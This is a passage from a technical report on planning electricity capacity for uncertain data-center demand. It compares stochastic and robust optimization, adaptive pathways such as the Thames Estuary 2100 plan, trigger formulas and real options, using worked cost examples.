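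The results with wrong probabilities are stronger evidence for the method. Even when the planner was off by more than 50 percentage points on at least one project, the stochastic plan cost $38.5 million on average. But building for all seven projects was cheaper in about one case in six.

These results all assume that each project succeeds or fails independently, which is unlikely for data centers that all rely on growth in AI. If seven independent projects each have an even chance of opening, all seven open less than 1 percent of the time. If the projects are completely linked, all seven open half the time and none open the other half. A planner who uses the independent figure would spend too little on preparing for all seven to open or for none to open.

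The study's numbers give a rough idea of the effect. In the case with two unlikely projects, each has a 10 percent chance of opening. If the other five all open, the stochastic plan leaves about 870 megawatt-hours a year unserved on average when the two are independent, and about 1,300, or roughly 50 percent more, when they always open together. The plan would still be cheaper than building for everyone in this case, but by a smaller margin. Testing the plan against wrong probabilities doesn't address this problem, because a planner can have every project's chances right and still be wrong about how likely they are to open together. Dong and colleagues leave linked projects to future work.

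*Stochastic Long-Term Joint Decarbonization Planning for Power Systems and Data Centers* (2025), a study of PJM, multiplies computing demand in every location by the same uncertain growth factor, so demand rises or stalls everywhere at once. This accounts for a general slump but not for the chance that a campus is built in one county instead of another. A planner needs to account for both, for example by creating scenarios in which AI investment booms or collapses and giving each project a chance of opening that depends on the scenario.

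The network study also leaves out line and plant failures, and it relies on a high price for unserved energy. As that price rises, the stochastic plan gets closer to building for everyone.

### Robust optimization and its uncertainty budget

Robust optimization does without probabilities. The planner states a set of possible futures and chooses the plan with the lowest cost in the worst of them:

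choose x to minimize C(x) + maxₛ Qₛ(x)

Robust optimization differs from stochastic planning only in using the largest Qₛ instead of the average. In the example, the method selects the 6 GW plan, which never costs more than $1.50 billion a year but has the highest maximum regret in the table above. Cost is highest when demand is highest, so robust optimization plans for the boom and gives no weight to waste in a bust. A planner who is equally worried about overbuilding should minimize the largest regret instead.

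Robust optimization gave the same plan as building for all seven projects on the Mid-Atlantic network, but a different plan on a second test network, where the worst combination of projects left some out. Power flows along every available path, so a new data center can draw power against the existing flow on a crowded line and relieve it. Preparing for every project is therefore not always the safest plan.

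Preparing for every uncertain factor to be at its worst at once leads to very expensive plans. To avoid this, analysts limit how many factors can be at their worst together, and call this limit the uncertainty budget, Γ (gamma). If seven factors are uncertain and Γ is 1, the planner prepares for seven cases, each with one factor at its worst. A budget of 2 gives 21 cases, and a budget of 3 gives 35. At zero the method is an ordinary single forecast, and at seven every factor is at its worst.

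Mantegna and colleagues applied this to California, using a copy of the state utility regulator's planning model. The seven factors include demand, the price of gas, the power available from other states, and the cost of solar, wind and storage. The planner decides now on power plants up to 2030 and on transmission up to 2045, because lines in California can take more than ten years to build. After the worst case appears, the planner can still choose the power plants for 2031 to 2045. Methods that allow this second round are called adaptive, and with them the planner avoids preparing today for problems that ordering plants later could fix.

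The robust model's plans included considerably more transmission inside California than the ordinary model's. The researchers then tested the plans in futures where two of eleven factors differed from the forecast. The robust plans required up to $1 billion a year in additional early spending, depending on the uncertainty budget, and saved more than $20 billion a year in the worst future. With an uncertainty budget of 1, the additional spending was negligible and the saving was still over $10 billion.

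The largest saving occurs in a future with higher demand and a shortage of wind and solar power from other states. California then needs more of its own renewable plants, and it can't bring their power to customers without new lines. Most of the saving comes from avoided outages, which the model values at a high price. If outage costs are left out, the saving is about $5 billion a year.

With a budget of 2, the lines add about $0.5 billion a year to early costs. A saving of $20 billion would justify this cost if the worst future had a probability of about 2.5 percent, and a saving of $5 billion would justify it at about 10 percent. This rough calculation ignores the fifteen years between the spending and the saving, which would raise both probabilities, and any benefit in milder futures, which would lower them.

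The study has a serious gap for planners worried about data centers. It tested demand at most 10 percent above the forecast and never below it. Some forecasts of data center capacity have risen by several times 10 percent within a year. The robust plans did as well as the ordinary one in the favorable futures, but those futures had cheap geothermal power or a longer life for a nuclear plant, and none had a data center bust. The finding that additional lines cost little and rarely go to waste is therefore untested when demand falls short of the forecast, which is when overbuilding does the most harm.

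### Between average and worst case

Planners who only half trust their probability estimates can use distributionally robust optimization. The planner gives each future a probability and a margin of error, then chooses the plan with the lowest average cost under the least favorable probabilities within those margins. Magableh, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this method in *Risk-Averse Power System Resilience Planning Under AI Data Center Demand Growth*, and also give extra weight to the average of the most expensive outcomes. Their test covers only 25 scenarios on a local network, and it concerns where to place mobile batteries and generators before an emergency rather than what to build.

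In the example, each level of demand starts with a probability of one third, and each probability could be wrong by up to 15 percentage points. In the worst case, the chance of needing 6 GW rises to 48 percent and the chance of needing 1 GW falls to 18 percent. The original staged plan then costs an average of $1.33 billion a year, while building 3 GW and holding options on another 3 GW costs $1.28 billion. The second plan has the lower worst-case cost once the margin of error exceeds about 7 points. A utility that thinks its probabilities could be off by more than that should build more than 1 GW at the start.

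### Are the worst cases arbitrary?

Critics of these methods say that the choice of worst case determines the resulting plan. Adding a 10 GW future to the example changed which plan had the smallest maximum regret, and it would raise the capacity chosen under robust optimization from 6 GW to 10 GW. Planners also choose the uncertainty budget. A utility that wants to build could argue for a wide range of demand as easily as it could argue for a high probability of high demand.

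Mantegna and colleagues reply that people can agree on a plausible range more easily than on a probability. This is true of some factors. For example, supply limits cap demand in 2030, but they constrain demand in 2040 much less because manufacturers will have had time to expand.

A better defense is to examine the worst case. In California, trying several budgets showed that the first step provided much of the protection at almost no extra cost, which is useful to know whatever budget people prefer. Lempert and colleagues found that the worst future for their safety valve plan depended on later governments that cared nothing about human health. They suggested that the parties could throw out such a case or change the model, but warned against ignoring it too quickly, since perverse situations do sometimes occur. Planners can also limit how much an extreme case distorts the plan by asking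 how likely it would have to be to change their choice. A 10 GW future that matters only if its probability is above 40 percent can stay on the list without determining the plan.

### Why planners rarely use these models

Almost no utility or grid operator uses a capacity expansion model that accounts for long-term uncertainty. Mantegna and colleagues know of only a handful of exceptions, including the Oregon utility Portland General Electric. Many models that companies call stochastic vary only the weather, for which the companies have long records. A regulator told that a plan came from a stochastic model should ask whether the model varied the number of data centers.

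The researchers attribute this partly to software, since most commercial programs lack these methods, and partly to time, since ordinary models of a real grid already take hours or days to solve. The California team developed a shortcut that divides the uncertainty budget between costs and everything else, which made the most demanding cases about ten times faster to solve. It handles many uncertain costs easily, but the number of combinations still multiplies with each additional uncertain quantity of another kind, such as load. The researchers think it can manage five to ten of these quantities. Seven data centers that may or may not open make 128 combinations, and twenty make more than a million, so a utility with many proposed data centers would have to group them.

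Robust decision making is easier to adopt because a planner can use the existing model. Checking how a finished plan performs in a given future takes much less computing than searching for the cheapest plan, and a utility can run the checks in parallel. Mantegna and colleagues recommend using robust models alongside ordinary ones and testing all the plans in the same futures. They concede that simple scenario analysis is probably enough when the planner has only a few choices.

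A stress test covers only the plans that someone puts into it. The table for the example utility would not have helped if nobody had thought of starting with 3 GW and buying options on the rest. In California, the optimization model found lines that the ordinary procedure had left out. A utility that can run such a model only a few times could use it to find promising plans, then test them in many more futures, including a bust.

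## Building in steps with agreed triggers: adaptive pathways

A utility that holds options still has to decide when to use them. The example utility did best by building 3 GW and holding options on another 3 GW, but that result assumed it would order the rest in time. Engineers, regulators and customers who disagree about future demand can avoid part of the argument by agreeing beforehand which evidence will trigger which order. Planners call this kind of plan an adaptive pathway, a sequence of possible steps with agreed conditions for moving from one to the next.

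### Finding when each step stops being enough

The method comes largely from Dutch water management, where planners have to protect a low-lying delta without knowing how fast the sea will rise. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) begins with a measurable definition of success. For the Rhine delta, success meant no floods for a hundred years and water shortages no more than about once in ten years.

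Next they list possible actions and work out the conditions under which each would stop meeting the definition, which they call its adaptation tipping point. A dike of a given height stops being enough at a particular sea level. The year the sea reaches that level is the dike's "sell-by date", which varies by scenario. The date only has to be roughly right, for example 40 to 60 years from now.

The planners then draw the actions as lines on a diagram like a metro map. Each line ends at its tipping point, where the planners have to switch to another action. In the researchers' illustration, the current policy starts to miss its targets after four years, and there are four possible replacements. Two would last a century in every scenario, a third would last a century in all scenarios but one, and the fourth would last only about five years. A scorecard compares the costs and side effects of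 each route.

From this map, planners choose a few preferred routes, take the first step and do whatever keeps the later steps available. They also choose which indicators to monitor and the values, called triggers, at which they will order the next step. A trigger has to come before the tipping point, because construction takes time.

Haasnoot and colleagues tried the method only on a simplified version of the Dutch problem and acknowledge that no short-term test can prove a planning method works. Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation*, reviewed 238 later papers and found that the approach was moving from theory into practice. They named long-term planning and funding among the problems still to solve.

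### The Thames Estuary

The best-known working example is the Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which protects London from flooding. The Environment Agency, the public body that manages flood risk in England, published it with its partners in 2012. They based the plan on a sea level rise of 90 centimeters by 2100 but designed it to cope with up to 2.7 meters, according to the agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016). The agency checks indicators of change every five years and updates the plan every ten.

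One indicator is how often the agency closes the Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river in east London. Engineers need time between closures for maintenance, so the agency set a limit of 50 closures a year on average. Higher walls upstream would let the agency leave the gates open on more high tides. Brand and Haigh's *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool* describes a model that simulates many combinations of sea level, tides and storms to estimate when closures will reach the limit. Partly because of its results, the agency decided to bring forward the first raising of the upstream walls by 15 years.

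| Step | Deadline in the 2012 plan | Deadline after the 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
| Raise walls downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise walls upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose a replacement or upgrade for the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the replacement or upgrade working | 2070 | 2070 |
| Raise upstream walls again | 2100 | 2090 |

In its ten-year review, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), the Environment Agency said it would change these dates as evidence arrived, but not the heights of the walls. People who disagree about how fast the sea will rise can still agree on how high the walls must be for a given sea level.

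The deadline for starting work on the barrier's replacement moved earlier for a different reason. The Environment Agency still expects the sea to outgrow the present barrier around 2070, but it now allows 30 years instead of 20 to choose, approve and build the new one. Its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* also lengthens the planning time for the downstream walls from 5 years to between 10 and 15, and monitoring sea level alone would not have revealed either change.

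Seven options for the Thames Barrier remain open. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* says that to keep them open, the agency will need rights to land for every option until it chooses one, because land along the estuary is in high demand. The agency has marked out search areas of 4 and 7 square kilometers for a possible new barrier.

A utility has a harder job than the Thames engineers. Sea level at the mouth of the Thames has risen by 3.6 millimeters a year since 1990, and even if that rate accelerates, the engineers will have decades to respond. Data center load could use up a utility's spare capacity in under three years, and it can also fall. Developers also go where they can get power soonest, so the load depends partly on what the utility builds, whereas building flood walls doesn't change the sea level.

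### When to place the order

A utility can calculate its trigger from three numbers:

trigger = capacity − growth × lead time

The load added while a utility waits for new equipment equals the growth rate multiplied by the lead time, so the utility has to order while it still has at least that much spare capacity.

Suppose the example utility has 3 GW of capacity for large loads and has not yet connected any. New capacity takes three years. If load grows by 0.5 GW a year, 1.5 GW will arrive in that time, so the utility should order more capacity when load reaches 1.5 GW.

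| Growth, GW a year | Lead time, years | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 GW |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 GW |
| 1.2 | 3 | Below zero, so the order is already half a year late |
| 1.2 | 1 | 1.8 GW |

At 1.2 GW a year, customers will fill the 3 GW in two and a half years, six months before anything ordered today can open. Cutting the lead time to one year moves the trigger to 1.8 GW, which gives the utility a year and a half to watch demand before it commits. This is the main value of securing land, permits or a place in a manufacturer's queue early.

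Lead times can also lengthen while the utility waits for load to reach the trigger, as they have for gas turbines. If the utility expects a lead time of three years and the manufacturer then quotes five, the trigger at the slower growth rate drops from 1.5 GW to 0.5 GW. A utility with 1 GW of load that thought it could wait another year to order should have ordered a year ago.

Misjudging growth can cost more. Suppose the utility expects load to grow by 0.5 GW a year and waits until it reaches 1.5 GW to order equipment, but load grows by 1.2 GW a year. The utility orders after 15 months, and the equipment enters service three years later, when load is 5.1 GW. By then the shortage has lasted 21 months and, at $0.60 billion a year for each missing gigawatt, has cost about $1.1 billion. If the utility had ordered on the first day, the shortage would have cost about $0.09 billion.

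Delays are expensive for any plan that relies on options. If customers need 6 GW, the staged plan that starts with 1 GW costs $1.90 billion a year when the other 5 GW is ready. In a year when none of that 5 GW has opened, the utility pays $3.40 billion, made up of $0.25 billion for the first gigawatt, $0.15 billion in option fees and $3.00 billion for the shortage. A utility that starts with 3 GW pays $1.74 billion a year when the rest is ready and $2.64 billion when none of it has opened. This is a strong reason to start with more capacity when lead times are long.

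### A pathway for a utility with a large pipeline

The utility should first add resources that it can get quickly and in small amounts, such as solar panels, batteries and agreements with customers to use less at peak times. It can then stop after any batch if the expected customers don't arrive. It can also get more from its existing lines. *Transmission Planning with Large Loads* (Pfeifenberger, Lasher and Okullo, 2026) notes that high-performance wires can double a line's capacity without new towers, and that devices and software that steer power away from crowded lines can add capacity within months.

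A new transmission line would come next, but it can take more than ten years to plan and build. If demand grows by 0.5 GW a year, the trigger for a ten-year line is minus 2 GW, which means the utility should have ordered it four years before its first customer connected. The utility can avoid this by securing a route and permits now, which is slow but comparatively cheap, and leaving the expensive construction until later. The pathway below assumes that construction then takes three years and the line brings in 1.5 GW, and that large gas plants take four years and add another 1.5 GW.

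| Step | What the utility orders | Evidence that triggers the order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 3 GW of solar, batteries, line upgrades and flexible demand, plus a route and permits for a new line | None for the first batch, then signed agreements for each later one |
| 2 | Construction of the line | Load of 1.5 GW, and signed agreements with deposits for more than 3 GW |
| 3 | Large gas plants | Load of 2.5 GW, signed agreements for more than 4.5 GW, and earlier signers building on schedule |

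The load figures come from the trigger formula, with load growing 0.5 GW a year. The utility also needs the other evidence because load passes both figures whether it stops at 3 GW or continues to 6 GW, so a utility that relied only on the formula would build the line and the plants in either case.

Waiting for contracts can also cost money, because a customer may sign only two years before it needs power, and the line would then open a year late. The resulting shortage would cost $0.15 billion if demand grew by 0.5 GW a year and $0.36 billion if it grew by 1.2 GW a year. The utility would pay that once, whereas building the line for customers who never came would cost it about $0.45 billion every year. Waiting for contracts is therefore worthwhile in this example.

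The case is weaker for the large plants. They would open two years late, and the resulting shortages would cost the utility $0.60 billion at the slower growth rate and $1.44 billion at the faster one. The utility could fill part of the gap with more batteries, or ask customers to sign earlier. Waiting until the campuses are under construction would delay the plants further, since a campus can be built in half the time a gas plant takes.

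The utility also needs conditions for stopping. If signed load drops back below 3 GW before construction begins, it should keep the route but not build the line.

RMI recommends a similar arrangement to state regulators. They would approve a first set of resources for demand that the utility has verified, then release later sets as customers sign agreements, post collateral and make progress on construction. RMI offers Colorado's Just Transition Solicitation, a staged purchase of new power supplies, as a model. The process combines a first request for proposals with filings on transmission, a supplementary request, a pool for additional need, and later resource plans. Developers can therefore submit proposals at several points, and regulators don't have to settle the whole amount at once. RMI doesn't say whether the process has saved Colorado's customers money.

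Grid operators are also moving toward building transmission in steps. In EPRI's *Planning Under Uncertainty* (2026), a seminar for grid planners, the PJM economist Emmanuele Bobbio described choosing a set of lines that would keep the grid reliable in several futures, then ordering only those needed soon. PJM would order the others as they were needed and revise the plan as it learned more. However, it can't coordinate the whole pathway because it doesn't plan power plants. Alberta's grid operator now requires projects to meet milestones before construction.

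These reviews need to be frequent. Federal rules require regional grid planners to reassess their long-term plans at least once every five years, and the Environment Agency checks its Thames indicators every five years. At 1.2 GW a year, the example utility's load would grow from zero to 6 GW in five years.

### Early steps that close off later ones

A cheap first step can rule out a better later step. In the Rhine delta, planners could protect land around the IJsselmeer, a large lake, either by raising the water level and the dikes or by keeping the current level and installing bigger pumps. The pumps would solve the flooding problem, but planners could then no longer raise the lake to store fresh water for droughts.

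Pfeifenberger and colleagues describe a similar trap on the grid. A utility connects a data center with a small local upgrade because a large line would take too long. In the next study, planners treat the upgrade as part of the existing grid, so the large line appears to solve a smaller problem and is harder to justify. After several rounds, the utility has spent more on small fixes than the large line would have cost. To avoid this, planners should check that a major upgrade leaves room for economical expansion before they approve it.

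Utilities can also build lines that are easy to enlarge. Pfeifenberger and colleagues compare three designs for an area that will need 800, 1,600 or 2,400 MW. The costs below include any later additions.

| First line, cost in $ million | 800 MW needed | 1,600 MW needed | 2,400 MW needed | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single 500-kilovolt circuit | 500 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 400 |
| Towers for two 500-kilovolt circuits, with the second added if needed | 550 | 600 | 1,100 | 300 |
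| 765-kilovolt line, run at 500 kilovolts at first | 650 | 800 | 800 | 200 |

The line that is cheapest when need is lowest has the largest regret. The other two lines cost $750 million on average, and the 765-kilovolt line has the smaller regret of the two.

But the comparison assumes that at least 800 MW will arrive. If the planners add a future in which no demand arrives, the best plan there is to build nothing, and the three plans have regrets of $500 million, $550 million and $650 million. The single circuit now has the smallest maximum regret. A utility should therefore wait for evidence that the first 800 MW is coming before it builds, and only then pay extra for a line that it can enlarge.

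Preparing for later expansion sometimes adds little to the cost of a project. Pfeifenberger and colleagues give the example of an old 230-kilovolt line that costs $800 million to rebuild. Making it ready for 345 kilovolts adds $100 million, and converting it later costs another $100 million and adds 1 GW. Without the preparation, the utility would need new lines costing $1 billion to $2 billion to add that gigawatt. Ignoring interest, the preparation lowers the expected cost if the chance of needing the extra gigawatt is above about 5 to 11 percent, depending on the cost of the new lines.

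### What adaptive models build differently

A utility can also use a computer model to choose the first step. EPRI uses the term "adaptive planning" for models that choose near-term investments and a roadmap of later adjustments together. This is a form of stochastic planning, whereas a deterministic model plans for one future at a time.

EPRI's *Quantifying the Impact of Large Load Uncertainty* compared the two approaches on hypothetical load cases that differed in how much load arrived, when, where and how flexible it was. Adaptive plans had lower expected costs and better reliability. EPRI's companion paper, *Long-Term Electric System Planning Under Load Uncertainty*, reports that adaptive plans also tended to include a wider mix of resources, add solar and short-duration batteries earlier, and retire dependable older plants more slowly. Keeping an old plant open is much like holding an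 option, because the utility can still close it once it knows the load isn't coming.

The lower expected cost partly results from the method itself, as with other stochastic plans. The reliability result is less clear-cut, since EPRI's *Navigating Large and Uncertain Loads in Long-Term Planning* calls the two approaches comparably reliable.

Benjamin Hobbs of Johns Hopkins University estimated the benefit in an EPRI seminar, *Some Methods for Generation & Grid Optimization Under Long-Run Uncertainties*. His model of the western grid has eight scenarios that combine different fuel prices, technology costs, climate policies and rates of demand growth. The model chose one set of lines to build immediately and could add more after learning which scenario had occurred. On the Bonneville Power Administration's network, the first set cost $706 million, compared with $934 million for a plan based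 on a single middle scenario. Across the whole western grid the two totals were nearly equal, at $5.24 billion and $5.31 billion, because the adaptive plan delayed some lines and enlarged others.

Choosing the first lines this way saved an average of $320 million for Bonneville's lines and $1,675 million for the whole western grid, in present value. The savings for the whole grid are about a third of the first round of spending. An earlier test by Hobbs and colleagues is stronger evidence for the method. Lines chosen with five scenarios did better than lines chosen with one when both were tested on 15 scenarios that had not been used to choose them.

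Two of the model's assumptions fit data centers poorly. It assumed that demand grows by no more than about 2 percent a year, well below the 5.7 percent that planners' national forecasts imply. It also assumed that the utility knows exactly which scenario it is in before making its second decision. A real utility would still be guessing, so it should expect to save less from the same freedom to adjust. *Trends in Stochastic Modeling for Integrated Resource Planning* (Moglen, 2024) rated adaptive planning "rare" in utilities' resource plans.

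### Noisy indicators and ignored triggers

Even on the Thames, some indicators are hard to interpret. The Environment Agency's ten-year review found that river flows were increasing, but the agency could not tell whether the change was lasting or due to chance. It decided to keep collecting data, which a utility with customers waiting may not have time to do.

Large loads make the problem worse because each one adds a lot of demand at once. Suppose that 250 MW campuses connect at random, two a year on average, so average load growth is 0.5 GW a year. In about one year in seven, four or more will connect. A utility that put that year's growth into the trigger formula would order new capacity immediately, even though the underlying growth rate had not changed. If it used a three-year average instead, it would see a rate that high only about 2 percent of the time, but collecting the data would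 take three years, as long as the equipment takes to arrive.

A utility can detect faster growth sooner by counting campuses under construction than by waiting for meter readings, because a campus takes 12 to 24 months to build. Applications for connection come earlier still but are less reliable. *Transmission Planning with Large Loads* (2026), the full report that Pfeifenberger and colleagues presented for the Energy Systems Integration Group, warns that tracking these applications is not enough. Developers move their projects when a utility proposes, delays or cancels an upgrade. A surge of applications in one county may therefore reflect a line that the utility announced there, and planners who treat it as independent evidence for the line would be reasoning in a circle.

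Officials may not follow an agreed trigger, even when the signal is clear. A governor who wants to announce a new campus may press the utility to build before customers have signed, and a commission facing angry households may put off an order after the trigger has been reached. The people who agreed on the trigger may have left office by then. On the Thames, the agency owns only 12 percent of the flood defenses and depends on landowners and councils to raise many of the rest.

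Regulators can make a trigger harder to ignore by writing it into the order that approves the first step, naming who will measure it, and approving the next step in advance. They should not make the trigger fully automatic. Alberta's old rules triggered new transmission under a zero-congestion standard, without weighing the cost. The grid operator has replaced them with a framework that compares costs and benefits. A commission could keep the right to depart from a trigger but require itself to publish its reasons, including its estimate of what another year's delay would cost.

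## Which method fits which decision

Real options, robust decision making and adaptive pathways have different starting points but lead to similar plans for the example utility, whose customers will need 1, 3 or 6 GW. The table also includes robust optimization, which minimizes the worst possible cost, because it leads to a different plan.

| Method | Build now | Keep open | What the utility learns |
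|---|---|---|---|
| Real options, with equal odds | 1 GW | Options on 5 GW | Each gigawatt of options is worth up to $0.08 billion a year |
| Robust decision making | 3 GW | Options on 3 GW | Starting with 1 GW fails if customers need 6 GW and later capacity costs 40% more than planned |
| Adaptive pathway | A first batch, growing to 3 GW as customers sign | A line and gas plants, 1.5 GW each | Order the line at 1.5 GW of load and the plants at 2.5 GW, if enough customers have signed |
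| Robust optimization | 6 GW | Nothing | Yearly cost can't exceed $1.50 billion |

The first three plans stage the investment because an unneeded option costs $0.03 billion a year and an unneeded gigawatt costs $0.25 billion. Robust optimization gives these costs no weight, so its plan is to build everything at once.

The remaining disagreement is about whether to start with 1 GW or 3 GW, which depends on the price of later capacity. With equal odds, starting with 1 GW is cheaper on average only if each later gigawatt costs less than $0.33 billion a year. The planned price is $0.30 billion. A 10 percent price increase, or equipment that is late for one year in ten, would erase the 1 GW start's advantage. Gas plant prices have recently risen by much more than 10 percent, so the utility should start with 3 GW.

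### Five tests

| | Real options | Robust decision making | Adaptive pathways |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the planner must know | The cost of each option, and rough odds or a volatility | A range for each uncertainty, and some candidate plans | A definition of success, lead times and something to measure |
| What the planner gets | A price for flexibility | The conditions under which a plan fails | A sequence of steps, with a trigger for each |
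| Work | A spreadsheet, if there are few choices | Thousands of model runs | Anything from a workshop to 200,000 model runs |
| Can opponents check it? | Yes for a table of outcomes, hardly for the threshold formula | Yes, and they can add their own plans and futures | Yes, by comparing load with the trigger |
| Demand range of tenfold or more | Options cope well, but the threshold formula breaks down | Copes if someone proposes plans for the extremes | Copes unless load grows too fast for the lead time |

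Adding back the 10 GW future makes the example's range tenfold again. The best fixed plan, building 6 GW, then has a largest regret of $1.40 billion a year, compared with $0.71 billion for starting with 3 GW and holding options on another 7 GW. Including the 10 GW future adds $0.12 billion a year in option fees but doesn't change the first construction order. In practice, the utility might not find anyone willing to sell options on 7 GW.

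Adaptive pathways work across a wide range of final demand because the utility can set its trigger without knowing where growth will stop. They fail when load grows by more than the utility's spare capacity before new equipment can arrive. A utility with 3 GW of spare capacity and a three-year lead time reaches that limit when load grows by 1 GW a year.

### Studies that ran two methods on one problem

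The closest test is a power plan for Bangladesh. *How to Assess Uncertainty-Aware Frameworks for Power System Planning?* (Spyrou, Hobbs and colleagues, 2024) compared robust decision making with stochastic planning, which minimizes average cost. The study combined different assumptions about demand, fuel prices, fuel supplies, temperature and flooding into 486 futures, found the cheapest plan for each, and sorted those plans into seven groups. For robust decision making, it tested one plan from each group in all 486 futures. The stochastic model could choose any mix of investments but used only seven representative futures.

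The stochastic plan closely resembled the best of the seven candidate plans. It favored a power connection with India, which would be useful in every future, and put off plants near domestic coal mines that might never run. Its average regret was 10 percent lower than the best candidate's, a difference of about $60 million in a total cost of about $101 billion. The other six candidates had much higher regret, so having a good plan on the list mattered far more than which method the planners used.

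Robust decision making took more than twice as long to compute as stochastic planning, because the researchers had to work out later investments for seven plans in every future. But planners can then change the probabilities without repeating those runs, while with stochastic planning they have to solve the model again. Robust decision making also lets stakeholders propose their own plans. Spyrou and colleagues prefer stochastic planning when there are very many possible plans and robust decision making when there are a few distinct ones. No planners or stakeholders from Bangladesh took part, so the study can't show which method they would have trusted more. Its highest demand forecast for 2041 was also only 1.5 times its lowest, a much narrower range than utilities face with data centers.

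Kwakkel, Haasnoot and Walker (2016), in *Comparing Robust Decision-Making and Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways for model-based decision support*, applied both methods to a simplified stretch of the Rhine delta. With robust decision making, they tested 14 plans in 5,000 futures each and arrived at a single adaptive plan. With adaptive pathways, a computer searched 1,000 sequences of actions and kept 11. The only solution the two methods shared was raising the dikes to withstand a one-in-1,000 river flow. Even so, no pathway beat the robust decision making plan on every measure.

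The results of robust decision making depended on which plans the analysts tried first, and the analysts changed their definition of success partway through because the strict version produced too many failures to interpret. The pathway search was more thorough, but it needed nearly three times as many model runs and didn't show which combinations of conditions cause failure.

Kwakkel and colleagues also summarize earlier comparisons, which had mixed results. Two studies compared robust decision making with info-gap analysis, which measures how far conditions can drift from the best estimate before a plan fails, and got similar results. Another compared robust decision making with an economic optimization method from the British water industry and got quite different results. A comparison of real options with adaptation tipping points found that they have very different starting points and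 suggested using both. Because a second method may not confirm a plan, it is worth trying one on an expensive decision.

### Matching the method to the decision

A utility planning a transmission line that takes ten years can't wait for demand to appear, and a grid has too many possible combinations of lines to list by hand. The utility should use a stochastic or robust model to find candidates, then stress test them. The choice of model depends on how much the planner trusts the probabilities. On the second network that Dong and colleagues tested, the stochastic plan cost $25.5 million a year less than the robust (worst-case) plan when the probabilities were right, but only $7.8 million less when they were wrong. Once the utility has picked a line, it can use an adaptive pathway to secure the route early and decide when to build.

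**A gas plant for one customer.** Real options suit this decision because there are few choices and the main uncertainty ends on a known date, when the customer decides whether to sign. At the example's prices, the utility should order the plant if the chance that the customer will come is above 73 percent, reserve a turbine if it is between 10 and 73 percent, and do neither if it is below 10 percent. The reservation has to last until the customer decides.

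The newsvendor rule is enough for a yearly order of chips, as long as the company also checks that it could survive a year in which use falls. The rule balances the cost of buying one chip too many against the cost of buying one too few. A company that orders every year can correct a mistake in its next order. If it buys 20 percent too many chips and use grows by 50 percent a year, growth will absorb the surplus in a little over five months. The building and its power connection last much longer than one order, so they need a staged plan.

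A chip maker can build a new factory in stages, putting up the building first and installing the machines later. It can value that flexibility as a real option, but it also needs a stress test that includes its rivals' factories. High prices encourage every manufacturer to expand, so the new factories may all open at about the same time. A model in which chip prices don't depend on these decisions would miss that risk.

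**A simple table of plans and future scenarios is enough** if there are only a handful of distinct choices, as Mantegna and colleagues also conclude. It is also enough if one plan is best in every scenario, or if the utility can cheaply correct a mistake. A utility choosing between two standard transformer sizes for a substation doesn't need a thousand model runs. The table should still include a staged plan, such as installing the small transformer and leaving space for another.

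### Using the methods together

Australia's grid operator, the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), publishes a national plan for power plants, storage and transmission every two years. AEMO's *ISP Methodology* (2025) ranks candidate plans by their weighted average benefit and again by their largest weighted regret. Some candidates are versions of another plan with projects deferred, so AEMO can compare building now with waiting. If one candidate leads both rankings, people who disagree about which ranking matters more can still support it. If different candidates lead, the gap in their average benefit is the amount planners would give up to reduce the largest regret.

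AEMO tested its final 2026 plan against higher demand from data centers, among other changes. In a separate test, it assumed that projects would be late and more expensive. The transmission projects it wants to start now still produced significant benefits. One would expect new lines to do well when demand is higher, though, so a data center bust would be a harder test.

In *Flexible planning of low carbon power systems under deep uncertainty*, which uses data from the operator's 2022 plan, stochastic planning lowered both the average cost and the cost in the worst scenarios, compared with planning for one future at a time. This suggests that reducing one need not raise the other.

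Hobbs describes a later study of Bangladesh that combined stress testing with adaptation. The researchers listed candidate plans, found the futures in which each plan performed unacceptably, and changed the plan's later steps for those futures. They then chose the plan with the best worst case. Without adapting the plans, they might have rejected a good first investment because of a later problem that planners could fix.

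Real options and adaptive pathways can also be combined. *Economic Evaluation Methodologies to Support Proactive Adaptation to Sea-Level Rise* (Stroombergen and Lawrence, 2021) offers guidance and a basic tool for adding real options to a pathway. The pathway shows which steps remain available, and the option calculation shows how much it is worth paying to keep each one open.

A utility with a large pipeline could combine all three methods in this order:

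1. Use a stochastic or robust model, if it has one, to find candidate plans, and add staged plans by hand.
2. Test every candidate in many futures and describe the conditions under which each fails.
3. Turn those conditions into indicators and triggers.
4. Price the options needed to keep the later steps available.

Kwakkel and colleagues recommend linking the second and third steps. A tipping point usually defines failure by one variable, such as sea level, while a stress test can find a combination of conditions that causes failure, such as high demand together with late or expensive equipment. A utility that starts with 1 GW should therefore track manufacturers' quoted prices and delivery dates as well as its customers' load.

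### Judging a plan

A regulator or company board can rarely rerun the planner's model, but it can ask these questions:

1. **Do the futures differ in kind?** At least one should include a bust, and another should include demand that arrives faster than equipment.

2. **Is a staged plan among the candidates?** In the typical process that Moglen describes, planners test only the plans that were cheapest in some scenario, so they can miss the staged ones.

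3. **Do the random runs include whole data centers?** Of the 21 long-term plans Moglen reviewed, 90 percent varied load, typically with a smooth bell-shaped or similar distribution. Suppose a utility has a 5,000 MW peak and assumes a standard deviation of 100 MW. Five hundred runs would almost certainly all fall within 400 MW of the forecast, so none would show what happens if a 1,000 MW campus doesn't open.

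4. **When does the plan fail?** If the planner reports no failures, the futures were probably too mild. The board should also ask who defined failure and whether the definition changed during the study.

5. **What would change the choice?** The planner should state how likely a boom or bust would have to be before another plan became better.

6. **Are the options real?** Each should have a price, an expiry date and a seller who has agreed to it. A plan that describes later capacity as "flexible" without these is only a plan to order late.

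7. **Does each trigger leave enough time?** The regulator can check this using the lead times that manufacturers quote today. It should also be able to reopen its own approval. The AER's *Cost benefit analysis guidelines* (2024), from the Australian Energy Regulator, cover what can follow when a "reopening trigger" occurs after a project's cost-benefit test.

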